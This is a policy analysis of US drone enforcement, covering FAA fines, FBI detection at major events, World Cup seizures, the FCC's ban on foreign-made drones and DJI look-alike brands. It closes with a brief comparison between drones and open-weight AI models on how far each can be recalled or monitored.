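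Overreaction can also be dangerous. West warned in 2025 that people were calling for the authorities to shoot down "drones" that were probably misidentified, and some of them were planes.

Ignoring an alarm risks a collision or an attack. In the same example, if a crash would do €1 billion of harm, a €1 million closure is worthwhile when the chance of a crash is above 1 in 1,000. Because only 15% of alarms are real, a real drone would need at least a 0.7% chance of causing a crash. A careless pilot with a small camera drone seems less likely than that to cause one, but someone trying to hit an airliner seems more likely to. Most intruders are careless, including most of those whose drones police seized during the 2026 World Cup. But in June 2026, US prosecutors charged five men with plotting to fly drones carrying explosives over an event at the White House. *Playbook or Rental?*, an analysis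 from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites that case as a reason to prepare for the rare deliberate attack. It also reports that officials protecting the World Cup expected to have about 90 seconds to act after detecting a drone. In Upadhyay and colleagues' experiment, a full radio scan alone took 83 seconds.

To reopen a runway, an airport needs to know how far it can trust a detector that finds nothing, which is different from how far it can trust an alarm. Suppose a credible witness report makes it 50% likely that a drone is present. If a system that catches 90% of drones then finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9%, which may still be too high to let an airliner land. A second system that also catches 90%, and whose misses are unrelated to the first's, would bring it down to about 1% if it found nothing either. But if the suspected drone is controlled through a fibre-optic cable,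 a radio sensor would find nothing whether or not the drone was there, so the chance would stay at 50%.

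## What does it cost to enforce a no-fly zone?

When a drone alarm is real, someone still has to find the pilot, show that the flight broke a rule, and take the case through the FAA's lawyers or a court. Most cases end early because nobody finds the pilot.

### From alarm to penalty

An FAA case normally starts with an inspector at one of the agency's district offices. Inspectors told GAO for its 2019 audit that they cannot continue an investigation unless they identify the operator. At one office, air traffic controllers reported drone sightings every day, but inspectors didn't investigate them because the reports rarely indicated who was flying the drone. If there is a suspect, the inspector writes a report and a manager reviews it. FAA lawyers then check the evidence and propose a fine or action against the pilot's licence.

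Between October 2015 and October 2018, inspectors recorded about 5,500 drone occurrences and completed about 570 actions, roughly one for every ten occurrences. About 470 of those actions were educational, such as counselling or extra training. Only 51 were fines, ranging from $250 to $55,000, and three were suspensions or revocations of a pilot's certificate. The 5,500 occurrences include general inquiries, so inspectors acted on somewhat more than one in ten suspected violations.

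The effort each office made also mattered. Over those three years, 47 of the 78 offices took five or fewer educational actions, while one took 59. Managers at that office had made drones a priority and built relationships with local police.

The FBI has much better equipment at major events, where it sends teams to detect drones and find their pilots. Justice Department and FBI officials gave Congress counts of the results in three sets of testimony (Wiegmann 2022; Wiegmann and Wheeler 2024; Hardee and Torphy 2025).

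| Date of testimony | Operations | Unlawful drones detected | Operators located | Attempts to stop the drone with technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 70 | 974 | 279 (29%) | 50 (5%) |
| December 2024 | 139 | 1,624 | 500 (31%) | 129 (8%) |
| July 2025 | 73 | 1,210 | 377 (31%) | 173 (14%) |

The 2025 testimony lists fewer operations than the 2024 testimony, so the FBI probably changed what it counted, and the table doesn't show a reliable trend. But the share of pilots located hardly varies. Even with detectors running and agents nearby, the FBI failed to find the pilot about 70% of the time.

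### FAA fines and the fast track

In February 2026 the FAA (2026) reported 18 fines, from $1,771 to $36,770, for flights between 2023 and 2025. The largest was for flying near emergency aircraft during a wildfire. The legal maximum is $75,000 per violation. The FAA also suspended or revoked the licences of eight drone pilots in 2025.

Nobody knows how many violations there were in those years, but the National Football League (NFL) counts drones that enter the restricted airspace over its games. Its security chief, Lanier (2024), reported 2,845 in 2023, and DroneXL (2026) reports more than 2,000 in each of the last three seasons, or more than 6,000 in total. Even if all 26 FAA penalties had gone to pilots at NFL games, they would cover only about 0.4% of those flights, and most of the FAA's examples happened elsewhere.

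Counting only fines, the rate would be at most 0.3%. At that rate, the largest fine on the list would cost a pilot about $110 per flight on average.

The NFL has a reason to publicise a high count because it wants local police to have more power to stop drones, and one pilot can make several of the flights counted. But the count leaves out airports, wildfires and every other sport, and Lanier thinks it misses some drones at NFL games. The FAA's penalties also exclude criminal cases. After a drone interrupted a playoff game in Baltimore in January 2024, prosecutors charged its operator with three felonies, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

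Until January 2026, the FAA could deal with a careless pilot through advice or training. It then made legal action mandatory for flights that endanger the public, break airspace restrictions or help someone commit another crime. This sent more cases into a process the FAA describes as slow, and in April the agency introduced a fast track called DETER (Drone Expedited and Targeted Enforcement Response).

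According to the Federal Register (2026), the FAA sends a first-time violator a notice proposing a much lower penalty than usual. To accept, the pilot must sign it within 10 days of its date and either pay or surrender their licence for a shortened suspension. By signing, the pilot gives up the right to appeal and accepts a violation on their record. A pilot who refuses goes through the ordinary process, where the FAA may allege further violations.

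DETER applies only at times and places that the FAA chooses, starting with those where it expects many drones. Each pilot can use it only once, and it excludes weaponised drones, offences involving alcohol or drugs, flights used to further another crime, and violations of restrictions that protect the president and other dignitaries.

Faster settlements may help the FAA's lawyers keep up, but the FAA still has to identify a pilot before it can send a notice. If the FBI identified pilots at the same rate as in the past, about seven in ten unlawful pilots at major events would never receive one.

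### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, while the Palisades Fire was burning, Peter Akemann launched a drone from the top floor of a parking structure in Santa Monica to look at the damage. He flew it more than 1.5 miles and lost sight of it. The drone then hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting aircraft on loan from Quebec with two people on board, and made a roughly 3-by-6-inch hole in its left wing, according to the Department of Justice's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025). The crew didn't notice, and maintenance staff found the hole after the aircraft landed (ABC7, *FBI working to piece together drone that damaged super scooper*, 2025).

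The FBI had pieces of the drone, and the head of its Los Angeles office said agents would try to reconstruct the drone and trace its owner. Agents and police also went door to door asking for security camera footage, according to DroneXL (2025). Four other agencies helped with the case.

Epstein (2025), in *Drone Pilot Who Crashed into L.A. Fire Bomber in January Sentenced*, identifies the drone as a DJI Mini 3 Pro. With its standard battery, this model is just light enough to be exempt from registration and Remote ID when flown recreationally.

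Akemann agreed to plead guilty 22 days after the collision. A prosecutor said Akemann had admitted owning the drone only after the FBI searched his home. His lawyer said Akemann had not known about the collision and assumed that the drone had hit a tree or run out of power. Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025) reports that the judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison, a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution. He also received 30 days of home detention and 150 hours of community service.

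Prosecutors had asked for 30 days in prison and the defence for none. The judge said a prison sentence was necessary to deter others, though courts rarely imprison people for this kind of misdemeanour.

The restitution covered repairs and the rent that Los Angeles County paid while it couldn't use the aircraft. Reports of how long the aircraft was out of service range from at least three days to about five, the figure in *Drone pilot agrees to plead guilty in collision that grounded aircraft* (Winton and Fry, 2025). Restitution couldn't replace the lost flying time. ABC7 reported that only two Super Scoopers were available, so the collision grounded half of them during a fire that killed 12 people.

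Akemann's fine and restitution came to $156,500, more than four times the largest fine on the FAA's list. Many other people flew drones over the burned neighbourhoods, and their videos spread widely online. The FAA can punish such pilots even if they hit nothing, as it did with the $36,770 fine, but the FBI had no wreckage it could use to trace them.

Akemann's lawyers also cited his reliance on DJI's geofence. After a man in Oregon was convicted of breaking a temporary flight restriction, his lawyer wrote to the court that he had believed his Chinese-made drone would not operate in a restricted area (Haub (2025), in *Sentencing Letter*). Both men had an interest in blaming the drone, but some pilots probably do assume that if a drone takes off, it is allowed to fly.

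### The 2026 World Cup

No American no-fly zones have had more resources than those at the 2026 World Cup. The United States hosted 78 matches in 11 cities over 39 days. The FAA declared nearly 250 temporary flight restrictions over stadiums, fan festivals, team hotels and training sites. Stadium restrictions had a radius of three nautical miles and reached up to 3,000 feet.

Authorities detected nearly 1,600 drones in restricted airspace at the World Cup, according to The Drone Girl's *700+ drones seized at World Cup* (2026). They seized more than 700, according to the Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026). That is about 44% of the drones detected, higher than the FBI's 31% rate for finding operators at earlier events. The two rates are not quite comparable, because police can seize a drone without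 finding its pilot, or find the pilot and not seize the drone.

The Miami Herald's *Inside the FBI's battle to keep drones out of World Cup sites* reports that officers most often went to the pilot in person, and that most pilots were very surprised. In Los Angeles, the FBI also took control of some drones that came close to the stadium and landed them. FBI Director Kash Patel's statement that the agencies "took down over 700 drones" therefore gives a misleading picture of the work.

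Many seizures may not have led to a charge. Axios' *How law enforcement is stopping drones at the World Cup* reported an early count from Kansas City of 22 drones detected, 16 seized and at least five federal criminal citations.

For many pilots, losing the drone was probably the main punishment. Larger drones imported from China in 2025 had an average declared value of $1,446, so a 44% chance of losing one is an expected loss of about $630, nearly six times the $110 calculated earlier for FAA fines. Seizure also takes effect immediately, without waiting for the FAA's lawyers.

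### What did each seizure cost?

The federal government awarded $250 million in counter-drone grants before the tournament. That is about $357,000 for each of the 700 drones seized, or roughly 250 times the drone's value.

That figure overstates the tournament's share of the grants' cost. FEMA's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Grant Program* (2025) explains that the money also covered the Washington area, which was preparing for the country's 250th anniversary. More importantly, the equipment still works. In Kansas City, the software that combined sensor data for the tournament now helps manage everyday drone traffic, including Amazon deliveries.

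The table shows how much the cost per seizure falls if some of the expense is assigned to later events. The Kansas City column uses the $11.4 million grant and 48 seizures reported by The Drone Girl.

| Share of the grant charged to the World Cup | All host cities | Kansas City |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $357,000 | $238,000 |
| 50% | $179,000 | $119,000 |
| 20% | $71,000 | $48,000 |
| 10% | $36,000 | $24,000 |

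The 20% row applies if the equipment lasts five years and the tournament is charged for one of those years. That row excludes maintenance. According to CSIS, the grants run until September 2028 and pay for no maintenance after that. If maintenance costs 10% of the purchase price each year, the five-year cost rises by half, and the national figure in that row becomes $107,000.

The size of the Kansas City grant is also uncertain. Axios put it at $14 million, which would raise the full cost to $292,000 per seizure. CSIS lists an award of $14.2 million for the whole state of Missouri, so Axios may have reported the state's award as the city's.

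None of these sums includes wages. Every $10 million of staff time would add about $14,000 to the cost of each seizure. The FBI ran command centres, and federal air marshals had seized more than 300 drones by late June, according to FLYING (2026). The military and local police also contributed people and equipment.

It is also hard to know how many of the seizures the grants made possible. Philadelphia struggled to get its new equipment working in time because grant processing was delayed, yet the FBI's office there had seized 42 drones by some point in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI reports over 300 drone incursions during World Cup matches*. Kansas City had its system ready before the first match and made 48 seizures in the whole tournament. Federal teams with their own equipment could explain Philadelphia's total, and some cities have more people flying drones near stadiums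 than others.

A more basic flaw in cost per seizure is that it rises when deterrence works. If the warnings had persuaded everyone to leave their drones at home, there would have been no seizures, and the cost per seizure would have been infinite. Cost per violation prevented would be a better measure, but it requires an estimate of how many people would have flown without the warnings and patrols.

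The timing of the incursions is weak evidence about deterrence. Authorities had recorded more than 600 by 20 June, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026), or at least 60 a day over the first 10 days. If the final count of nearly 1,600 used the same definition, the average over the remaining 29 days was about 34 a day. News of seizures may have discouraged some pilots, but there were also fewer matches per day in the later rounds, which could account for much of the fall.

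### Mostly careless pilots

Most of the people caught at the World Cup seem to have been careless. Law enforcement sources told the Miami Herald that the pilots who received citations were hobbyists with no apparent intent to cause harm, and CSIS reports that very few of the pilots involved in the first 500 seizures were malicious. Ana Healander of Airspace Link, which supplied Kansas City's software, said most of the unauthorised pilots there had not checked for a flight restriction. Her company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells tools for telling harmless drones from dangerous ones, but her account matches what the police said.

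In this case, the government paid for equipment and patrols to do what a geofence with a current map could have done for almost nothing per flight.

Counter-drone teams also have to be ready for a deliberate attack, and that readiness could justify the expense even if they never seized a drone. If a successful attack would do $5 billion of harm, equipment costing $250 million would pay for itself by lowering the chance of one by five percentage points over the equipment's lifetime. The World Cup provides little evidence of whether the equipment lowers the risk that much, because no determined attacker is known to have tested it.

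The one prominent plot that summer was an alleged plan to use explosive drones at the White House. The authorities got their first lead from a suspect's mother, who reported her son's firearms purchases and online contacts four days before the event.

### Why Congress gave local police more power

Until December 2025, only a few federal agencies could legally bring down a drone. Congress had exempted them, but not police, from federal laws against disabling aircraft and intercepting communications. Those agencies were short of both money and people. In December 2024, an FBI official told Congress that the bureau spent about $500,000 on counter-drone work, according to DroneLife (2024).

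To illustrate the shortage, CSIS says that since 2018 venues had asked the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for counter-drone help 121,000 times and received it 77 times. The 121,000 figure comes from Wiegmann's testimony in July 2022. He said that officials had requested a federal risk rating for more than 121,000 events so that the events could receive counter-drone support, and that the FBI had covered 70 of them.

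Highpoint's *Countermeasures Briefing* (2022), an industry newsletter, described these rating requests the next day as 121,000 requests for counter-drone protection, but asking for a rating only makes an event eligible for support. In December 2024, Wiegmann and Wheeler gave a newer total of 240,000 events for which protection "could have been authorized". They put actual requests for help from state and local agencies at "thousands" a year.

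The origin of the 77 is unclear. It is close to the 73 operations in the FBI's 2025 testimony. If that is its source, CSIS combined a recent count of operations with a count of events that was three years older. The 77 also leaves out most of the work by DHS, which had deployed counter-drone equipment nearly 1,500 times to protect sites and other assets, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal.

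The FBI received thousands of requests a year for counter-drone teams, far more than it could meet. Its 139 operations covered about one in 1,700 eligible events, but that ratio is an unreliable measure of the shortage because many of those events were probably too small to need a team.

The SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress passed in December 2025, lets trained state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison staff detect drones and, where necessary, disable or seize them. It also makes repeat violations of restricted airspace a felony with up to five years in prison, according to DroneLife. The powers for local agencies expire at the end of 2031 (FCC, 2026).

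The detailed rules took effect on 1 July 2026, almost three weeks into the World Cup. Before then, 60 state and local officers who had completed a two-week FBI course worked as temporary federal officers under FBI supervision. The Justice Department and DHS issued the rules without the usual prior public consultation, citing the tournament and the anniversary celebrations, and accepted comments afterward until September.

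Under the new conditions described in Morgan Lewis' *Preparing for the Next Megaevent* (2026), an agency needs a plan for each operation, certified staff, and equipment from a federal list. It generally has to coordinate with the FAA before it can disable drones, and it must tell air traffic control as soon as it uses equipment to do so. AAAE's *Counter UAS Operations for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Operations* (2026) describes two levels of training, one for detecting drones and warning pilots and one for stopping drones. The FCC says an agency that takes action against a drone must report what it did, when and where, through a system set up by the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security.

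The law has removed one shortage, but trained officers are still scarce. FedScoop (2026) reports that the FBI expects to train another 250 people in counter-drone work by the end of the next fiscal year. The United States has tens of thousands of state and local police agencies, so most will still have nobody qualified to stop drones.

### Interference, privacy and wrongful seizure

Equipment that stops drones can also disrupt other systems. In April 2025 a Secret Service counter-drone device set off false collision alerts at Reagan National Airport near Washington, DroneXL reported. DHS warned before the World Cup that counter-drone systems could interfere with one another and leave gaps in coverage if agencies didn't coordinate. Coordination will get harder as more local agencies get their own equipment.

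For this reason, a local agency still needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission to use equipment that emits radio waves, even if DHS has approved the model. In July the commission sped up the process with a temporary nationwide authorisation for qualified agencies. The wireless industry group CTIA has asked the commission to reconsider, arguing that the ruling conflicts with its earlier interpretation of jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Agencies Establish Framework for State, Local Counter-Drone Operations* (2026). Phone companies have a commercial interest in protecting their signals, but people in a crowded stadium also need those signals to call for help.

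The privacy objection is about the data detectors can collect, which includes a drone's serial number, position and takeoff point, and the pilot's position. Wiegmann and Wheeler said the Justice Department's systems do not read text messages or emails or listen to calls. They also pointed out that some private organisations were already using detectors without clear legal authority or privacy rules, so a law setting limits could improve matters.

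Lanier argued that privacy matters less over a stadium during a game, because flying there is already illegal. This is reasonable for drones above the crowd, but a circle with a radius of three nautical miles covers about 37 square miles, which in a city includes many homes. A radio sensor can also pick up lawful flights outside the circle.

Police could also stop or seize the wrong aircraft. Many of the "drones" reported over New Jersey in 2024 were lawful planes and helicopters, as Daskal (2025), a former DHS lawyer, told the Senate. The new rules require counter-drone operators to know which authorised aircraft are nearby before they act.

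A more likely mistake is to seize a drone that has permission to be there. The Department of Transportation said that agencies at the World Cup treated each unauthorised drone as a potential threat, but news crews, police and fire departments were flying authorised drones in the same airspace. In Kansas City, 17 agencies shared a display that helped them tell authorised drones from unauthorised ones. An officer without that information may have only the pilot's word that a drone is authorised. If officers seize a commercial pilot's drone by mistake, the pilot can't work until they return it.

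## Do stricter national rules and import bans work better?

The United States never required geofencing, exempts light recreational drones from registration, and for years responded to most violations with advice. Its results might therefore reflect weak rules. The European Union, Britain, Japan and China all require more.

| | Who registers | Identification in flight | Limits inside the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
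| European Union | Operators of drones of 250 grams or more, or of lighter ones with a camera, except toys | Remote ID on most new models above 250 grams | The drone must warn the pilot about restricted zones |
| Britain | Since January 2026, pilots from 100 grams, and operators from 100 grams if the drone has a camera | Remote ID on most new class-marked drones since January 2026, and on most older ones from 2028 | As in the EU, a warning on most new models |
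| Japan | Owners of drones of 100 grams or more, since June 2022 | Remote ID, with an exemption for drones registered before that date | No general requirement |
| China | Owners of all civil drones, under their real names | The drone must transmit its identity | Geofencing, under a compulsory product standard |

Since January 2024, manufacturers have had to put a class mark on new models meant for the EU's lowest-risk category of flying. The classes that cover most camera drones above 250 grams require "geo-awareness" software, which must warn the pilot about restricted airspace but doesn't have to block the flight. DJI could therefore replace its European no-fly zones with warnings in the same month that the class marks became compulsory.

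The British and Japanese registration threshold of 100 grams closes a gap in the American system. Owners of a drone like DJI's Mini 4 Pro have to register in Britain or Japan even if they fly it only for fun. A manufacturer would have to cut the drone's weight by more than half to get below the threshold. The lower threshold also means that many more people with small, fairly harmless drones have to register.

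China goes furthest. Under a standard that took effect in May 2026, a new drone cannot fly until its owner has registered it under a verified name and activated it. The activation requirement stops owners from ignoring registration and flying anyway, a problem American regulators never solved. A revised civil aviation law followed in July, and since January police have been able to detain people for serious cases of unauthorised flying.

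This requires a state that can verify almost everyone's identity online, a registry that manufacturers' software can query, and manufacturers that the government can give orders to. DJI, whose home country is China, had 70% of the global market in 2024, according to Gates in *How a DJI Ban Could Impact the Drone Industry*. Lawful users lose some privacy because the state can link each flight to a person. They may also have to wait if the system can't read their documents, or if they bought a used drone from someone who never released the registration. Like geofencing, activation does nothing about home-built drones.

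Official incident figures cannot show which of these systems works best, because each authority counts something different. Airport incidents in Germany rose in 2025, the second year of class marks, but older drones without a mark could still fly, and police had new detectors. Britain's new registration rules explain little of the fall in prison incidents in the year to March 2026, because they were in force for only the last three months. Totals of registrations or police cases in Japan and China would leave out flights that nobody noticed, as they do in the United States.

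### What the American import ban stops

The United States can also control drones through the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) approval of radio equipment. The FCC has used this power to exclude drones based on where they were made, without requiring a geofence or any other safety feature as a condition of approval.

The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, and it can add to the list only when those agencies tell it to. On 21 December 2025 it received a determination from a group convened by the White House, and the next day it listed all foreign-made drones and their critical components. According to the FCC (2025), the agencies' reasons were possible attacks, unauthorised surveillance, data theft, and a dependence on foreign drones that was hurting American manufacturers.

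A new model on the list can't get FCC approval, so nobody can legally sell it. Models that the FCC had already approved can still be imported and sold, and owners can keep flying the drones they have. The FCC (2026) made clear in January that buyers can still get approved DJI models and parts for them, although Gates told security managers that they would not be able to buy new DJI drones or parts.

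For most companies, listing depends on where the equipment is made, regardless of the owner's nationality. DJI and its Chinese rival Autel face a stricter rule because a 2024 defence law names them. Their equipment would stay on the list even if they made it in the United States, and so would drones that a partner made under licence from either company.

The exemptions have grown since then. In January the FCC exempted drones on a list vetted by the Pentagon and drones assembled in the United States with at least 65% American components by value. It later extended both exemptions to January 2028. Manufacturers can also apply for individual approval if they commit to a plan to move production to the United States. *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that in June the FCC let in new Chinese toy drones after the Pentagon judged them "unsophisticated,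 low-risk toys".

Because approved models stay on sale, the ban only slowly changes which drones people fly. As a made-up example, suppose a city has 1,000 drones, 800 of them from listed manufacturers, and owners replace a fifth of all drones each year.

| What owners buy as replacements | Listed drones after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No listed makes at all | 640 | 410 | 262 |
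| Half are older approved models of listed makes | 740 | 654 | 598 |
| 80% are older approved models of listed makes | 800 | 800 | 800 |

The actual ban probably started near the bottom row and will move up as the approved models become outdated. If Chinese drones are a security risk today, the listing will do little to reduce that risk for several years.

### The look-alike brands

In September 2025, three months before the listing, the security researcher Konrad Iturbe published results from an automated search of FCC filings. He was looking for other companies' devices that used DJI's own radio protocol, which connects its drones to their controllers. According to DroneXL, the matches included the Specta drones that the Hong Kong company Cogito was selling on Amazon.

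Buyers hardly needed the program to suspect a link to DJI, since DroneDJ describes brands such as SkyRover and Specta as strikingly similar to DJI's products and often attractively priced. But a company can easily deny that a resemblance means anything, and a shared proprietary protocol is difficult to explain unless the companies share technology. The shared protocol does not show who owns the company, because a licence from DJI could produce the same match. Since the listing, though, such a licence would not help the seller, because the law covers licensed products too.

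The FCC sent letters of inquiry to Xtra, which sells action cameras, on 30 March 2026 and to seven drone companies on 8 May. It asked whether they were selling listed equipment in disguise. None of the eight replied. Cogito had named two American agents to receive official mail from the FCC, and both the email and the certified letter to one of them came back undelivered.

On 10 July the FCC proposed to fine each company $25,000, or $200,000 in total. The usual starting point for ignoring the commission is $4,000, and the legal maximum was $188,491, according to Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2026). A $25,000 fine equals the price of about 17 larger drones, at the average declared value of those imported from China in 2025. For a company that had sold 1,000 drones, the fine would come to $25 per drone. The FCC doesn't know how many the companies sold, which was one of the things it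 was trying to find out. The FCC says in its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture and Order* (2026) against Xtra that it has no precise information on how many products Xtra sold or when Xtra marketed them.

The fines are only for failing to respond to the FCC. The agency had not established that any of the products broke its rules, and its suspicions came largely from press reports and Iturbe's work. DroneXL's complaint that the government took ten months to act on public evidence is a little unfair, because DJI's equipment was not on the list for the first three of those months. The FCC sent its first letter 98 days after the listing and proposed a fine 200 days after it. But DroneXL is right that detection was not the obstacle, since one researcher had done it publicly and for free.

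The approval system missed at least one warning. Xtra received approvals for a camera on 23 December 2025, the day after the listing and more than two months after The Verge reported that Xtra's products were copies of DJI's.

### From fines to a ban on sale

On the same day, the FCC imposed a harsher penalty than the fine by suspending the codes that the eight companies need to get new products approved. A week later, in a notice of 17 July, the FCC (2026) proposed to end the import and sale of their existing products, using a procedure it had created in October 2025. The procedure lets it stop sales of an approved device without revoking the approval, so people who already own one can keep using it. If the FCC adopts the proposal, sellers will have 30 days to stop selling the products, apparently including stock already in the country.

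Oddly, a shop could keep selling an older DJI model but not its look-alike, because the proposal does not cover DJI's own approved drones.

The notice adds a ninth company, XAG, which makes crop-spraying drones and is open about where it makes them. XAG did answer the FCC, but asked for 60 more days on two questions because Chinese export controls might forbid it to answer them. The FCC holds that a foreign law does not excuse a company from answering. A company in XAG's position may be unable to satisfy both governments.

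Answering the FCC's letters has not protected anyone from the sales ban. Anzu Robotics, an American company whose drones come from Malaysia, replied in July and does not face a $25,000 fine. But in August the FCC proposed the same ban for Anzu's drones, citing reports of a licensing deal with a listed company. If a company is selling disguised DJI drones, a full answer could provide the evidence for a ban, while silence brings a $25,000 fine and some delay. The FCC made silence less attractive by acting on the approvals without waiting for answers.

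The case against Odyssey Robot went faster. To get a new drone approved, a company must certify that it did not produce the drone abroad, but the FCC's January guidance required "no specific documentation or evidence". Odyssey said it had made its drone in California and that a company called eTak had assembled it in Texas. Iturbe reported on 5 June that Odyssey's own test report came from a laboratory in Shenzhen and that the drone's radio signal matched that of a drone sold under another name. The FCC asked eTak, which denied any connection with Odyssey and said its Texas site only refurbished and recycled devices.

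The FCC revoked Odyssey's approvals on 11 August, 67 days after Iturbe's report, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Widens Drone Crackdown* (2026). A specific false statement was easier to check than a resemblance between two products. A phone call to Texas in January might have exposed the false statement before the FCC granted approval.

Laboratory reports are another weak point. Shenzhen STS, a lab whose tests appear in about 4,100 applications, admitted submitting falsified reports after the FCC found at least 40 with duplicated or false data. The identified reports covered phones, tablets and car diagnostic tools, not drones, but drone approvals rely on the same kind of paperwork.

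So far the FCC has mostly pursued small firms. It argues that banning the nine companies' products would do little economic harm because the companies have a very small market share. For the same reason, a ban would do little to reduce the number of Chinese drones. A second proposal from July would reach much further. According to Rupprecht Law, it would treat seven kinds of foreign-made drone and equipment as "military-grade", even if the FCC has already approved them. They include drones of 55 pounds or more, drones with thermal cameras or laser scanners, docking stations, and drones that can spray farm chemicals.

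Lawful users would bear most of the burden, including fire departments that use thermal cameras to search for people and farmers who use the sprayers. The FCC proposed to give sellers 180 days from early August, compared with 30 days for the nine companies, because more equipment is affected. Yet in June, when it banned older listed equipment with 10 days' notice, it warned that a delay would encourage importers to rush in more stock. Both concerns are reasonable, but a longer deadline that helps sellers also gives importers more time to stock up.

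### DJI in court

DJI asked the FCC in January 2026 to reconsider, then sued in a federal appeals court on 20 February. It argues that the FCC skipped required procedures, exceeded the powers Congress gave it and denied the company due process, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Drone Company Sues FCC Over Blacklisting* (2026). The first dispute was over whether the court could hear the case yet. In an April filing, DJI (2026) opposed dismissal but asked the judges to put the case on hold. The case was still pending in July.

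DJI says the listing could block 25 product launches in 2026, including cameras as well as drones (DroneDJ, *25 new DJI launches blocked by FCC, $1.5 billion at stake*, 2026). In May the company also presented a security assessment of two of its drone systems to FCC staff and argued that its equipment should not be on the list.

A court victory for DJI probably wouldn't remove the legal basis for the fines against the look-alike brands, although DroneXL suggests it would. A company has to answer the FCC whether or not its products turn out to be illegal. A victory could weaken the proposed sales bans more, but most of the drones might remain listed simply because they come from abroad.

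A separate case concerns the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which keeps DJI out of defence contracts but does not stop consumer sales. In August an appeals court found that the public record gave no reason to believe that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. It rejected DJI's three other arguments and sent the case back to a lower court, which may now look at the classified evidence (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*). The ruling leaves open whether the accusation is true, and it shows that outsiders can check little of the government's case.

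### Prices and American production

The ban is also meant to build up American manufacturers. The FCC says more than $4 billion has gone into American drone production and related manufacturing since the listing. Some of that investment might have come anyway because of military demand, and the figure doesn't show how many drones the factories have made or whether a farmer or a small police force can afford one.

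Lisa Ellman, head of the Commercial Drone Alliance, an industry group, said a month before the listing that American companies were still trying to compete with DJI's prices and needed time to move away from Chinese parts. The alliance supports that move but objected that the FCC had also cut off components from allied countries. The effect on prices may not become clear until shops run short of approved models. Until then, a stable price would be little evidence of whether American manufacturers could replace DJI, and a high one might only reflect buyers stocking up.

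### Losing the maker's help

The FCC's ban is about who controls the supply of drones, while the FAA and the police want to keep drones already in use away from aircraft. They often need the manufacturer's help to do that. The manufacturer can update maps, help investigators read a flight record and fix security flaws, as DJI did after the 2023 study of its drones.

The listing put this at risk because the FCC counts a drone's software among its critical components, and the agency's older rules prevent companies from modifying approved equipment once it is on the list. A strict reading could have stopped DJI from repairing drones that Americans were still allowed to buy and fly. The FCC avoided this by exempting software updates for approved drones at least through the end of 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, but a drone can easily last longer than that.

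Import bans can also discourage a manufacturer from spending money on safety features that no law requires, because it has less reason to please regulators if it expects its next model to be excluded whatever it does. heise online raised the possibility that this was why DJI dropped its American geofence, but DJI had already withdrawn its geofence in Europe, so the American decision is poor evidence that the expectation of exclusion has changed its behaviour.

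Supporters of the ban can reply that needing DJI's help is itself the danger. A company that can send a safety update to most American drones could also send a harmful one, perhaps under orders from Beijing. Brian Harrell, a former homeland security official quoted by Gates, says the risk of data theft is "real, especially for critical infrastructure owners and operators". Someone who finds that risk unacceptable may willingly give up some cooperation on preventing collisions. But while the old drones keep flying, the country still depends on DJI and has a worse relationship with it.

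The look-alike brands make cooperation even harder. If a Specta drone has a dangerous fault, the FAA can't assume that DJI will accept responsibility for it, and Cogito has already ignored two federal letters.

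## How far do open-weight AI models resemble drones?

DJI can still send a software update to a drone it sold years ago, but the developer of an open-weight AI model can't update copies of the trained parameters (the weights) that people have already downloaded. In other ways, AI may be easier to control than drones. The comparison below is an inference from the drone record and from tests of AI models.

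| Property | Mass-market drones | Open-weight AI models | Harder to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more copy | About $1,400 for a larger Chinese import | A download and some disk space | AI |
| Number of makers | One company dominates | A handful train the strongest models, but anyone can modify them | AI, slightly |
| Updates and recalls | The maker can send updates, though owners can refuse them | The maker can't change or withdraw existing copies | AI |
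| Visibility from outside | Radio sensors, radar, cameras and witnesses, all with errors | Hosting companies can see use on their own servers, but private use is hidden | AI |
| Distance from the target | Usually within radio range | Any distance, including from abroad | AI |
| Hardware needed | The drone and a controller | Costly servers for the strongest models, a gaming computer for weaker ones | Drones |
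| Speed of improvement | Larger loads and higher speeds over several years | Each advance by closed models reaches open ones within months | AI |
| Worst plausible harm | Loss of an airliner, or an attack on a crowd | Attacks on software that millions of people use, with no clear upper limit | Probably AI |
| Share of lawful use | Probably most flights | Probably most use | Similar |

### Copies that nobody can recall

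Open-weight models are easier to copy and move across borders than drones. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud computing company Yotta Labs (2026). They fit on an ordinary two-terabyte disk, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download them in about three and a half hours. A thousand more drones would cost around $1.4 million, and someone would have to build them and get them through customs. Anyone with the weights of Kimi K3 can make a thousand more copies without a factory and send them abroad over the internet without going through customs.

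Developers of closed models keep the weights private and offer access through a service they control, so they can watch for misuse, repair safeguards, ban users and withdraw a model. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers permanently lose these options when they release the weights.

The developer's best opportunity to strengthen safety controls is therefore before release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 for two weeks to do this, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. DJI, by contrast, could still update its drones after hackers broke their limits in 2017.

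The free software those hackers released is the closest match to an open-weight model in the drone record. The Russian "1001" software was more like a closed model, because its developers supplied it only from their own server.

### No aircraft to see and no pilot nearby

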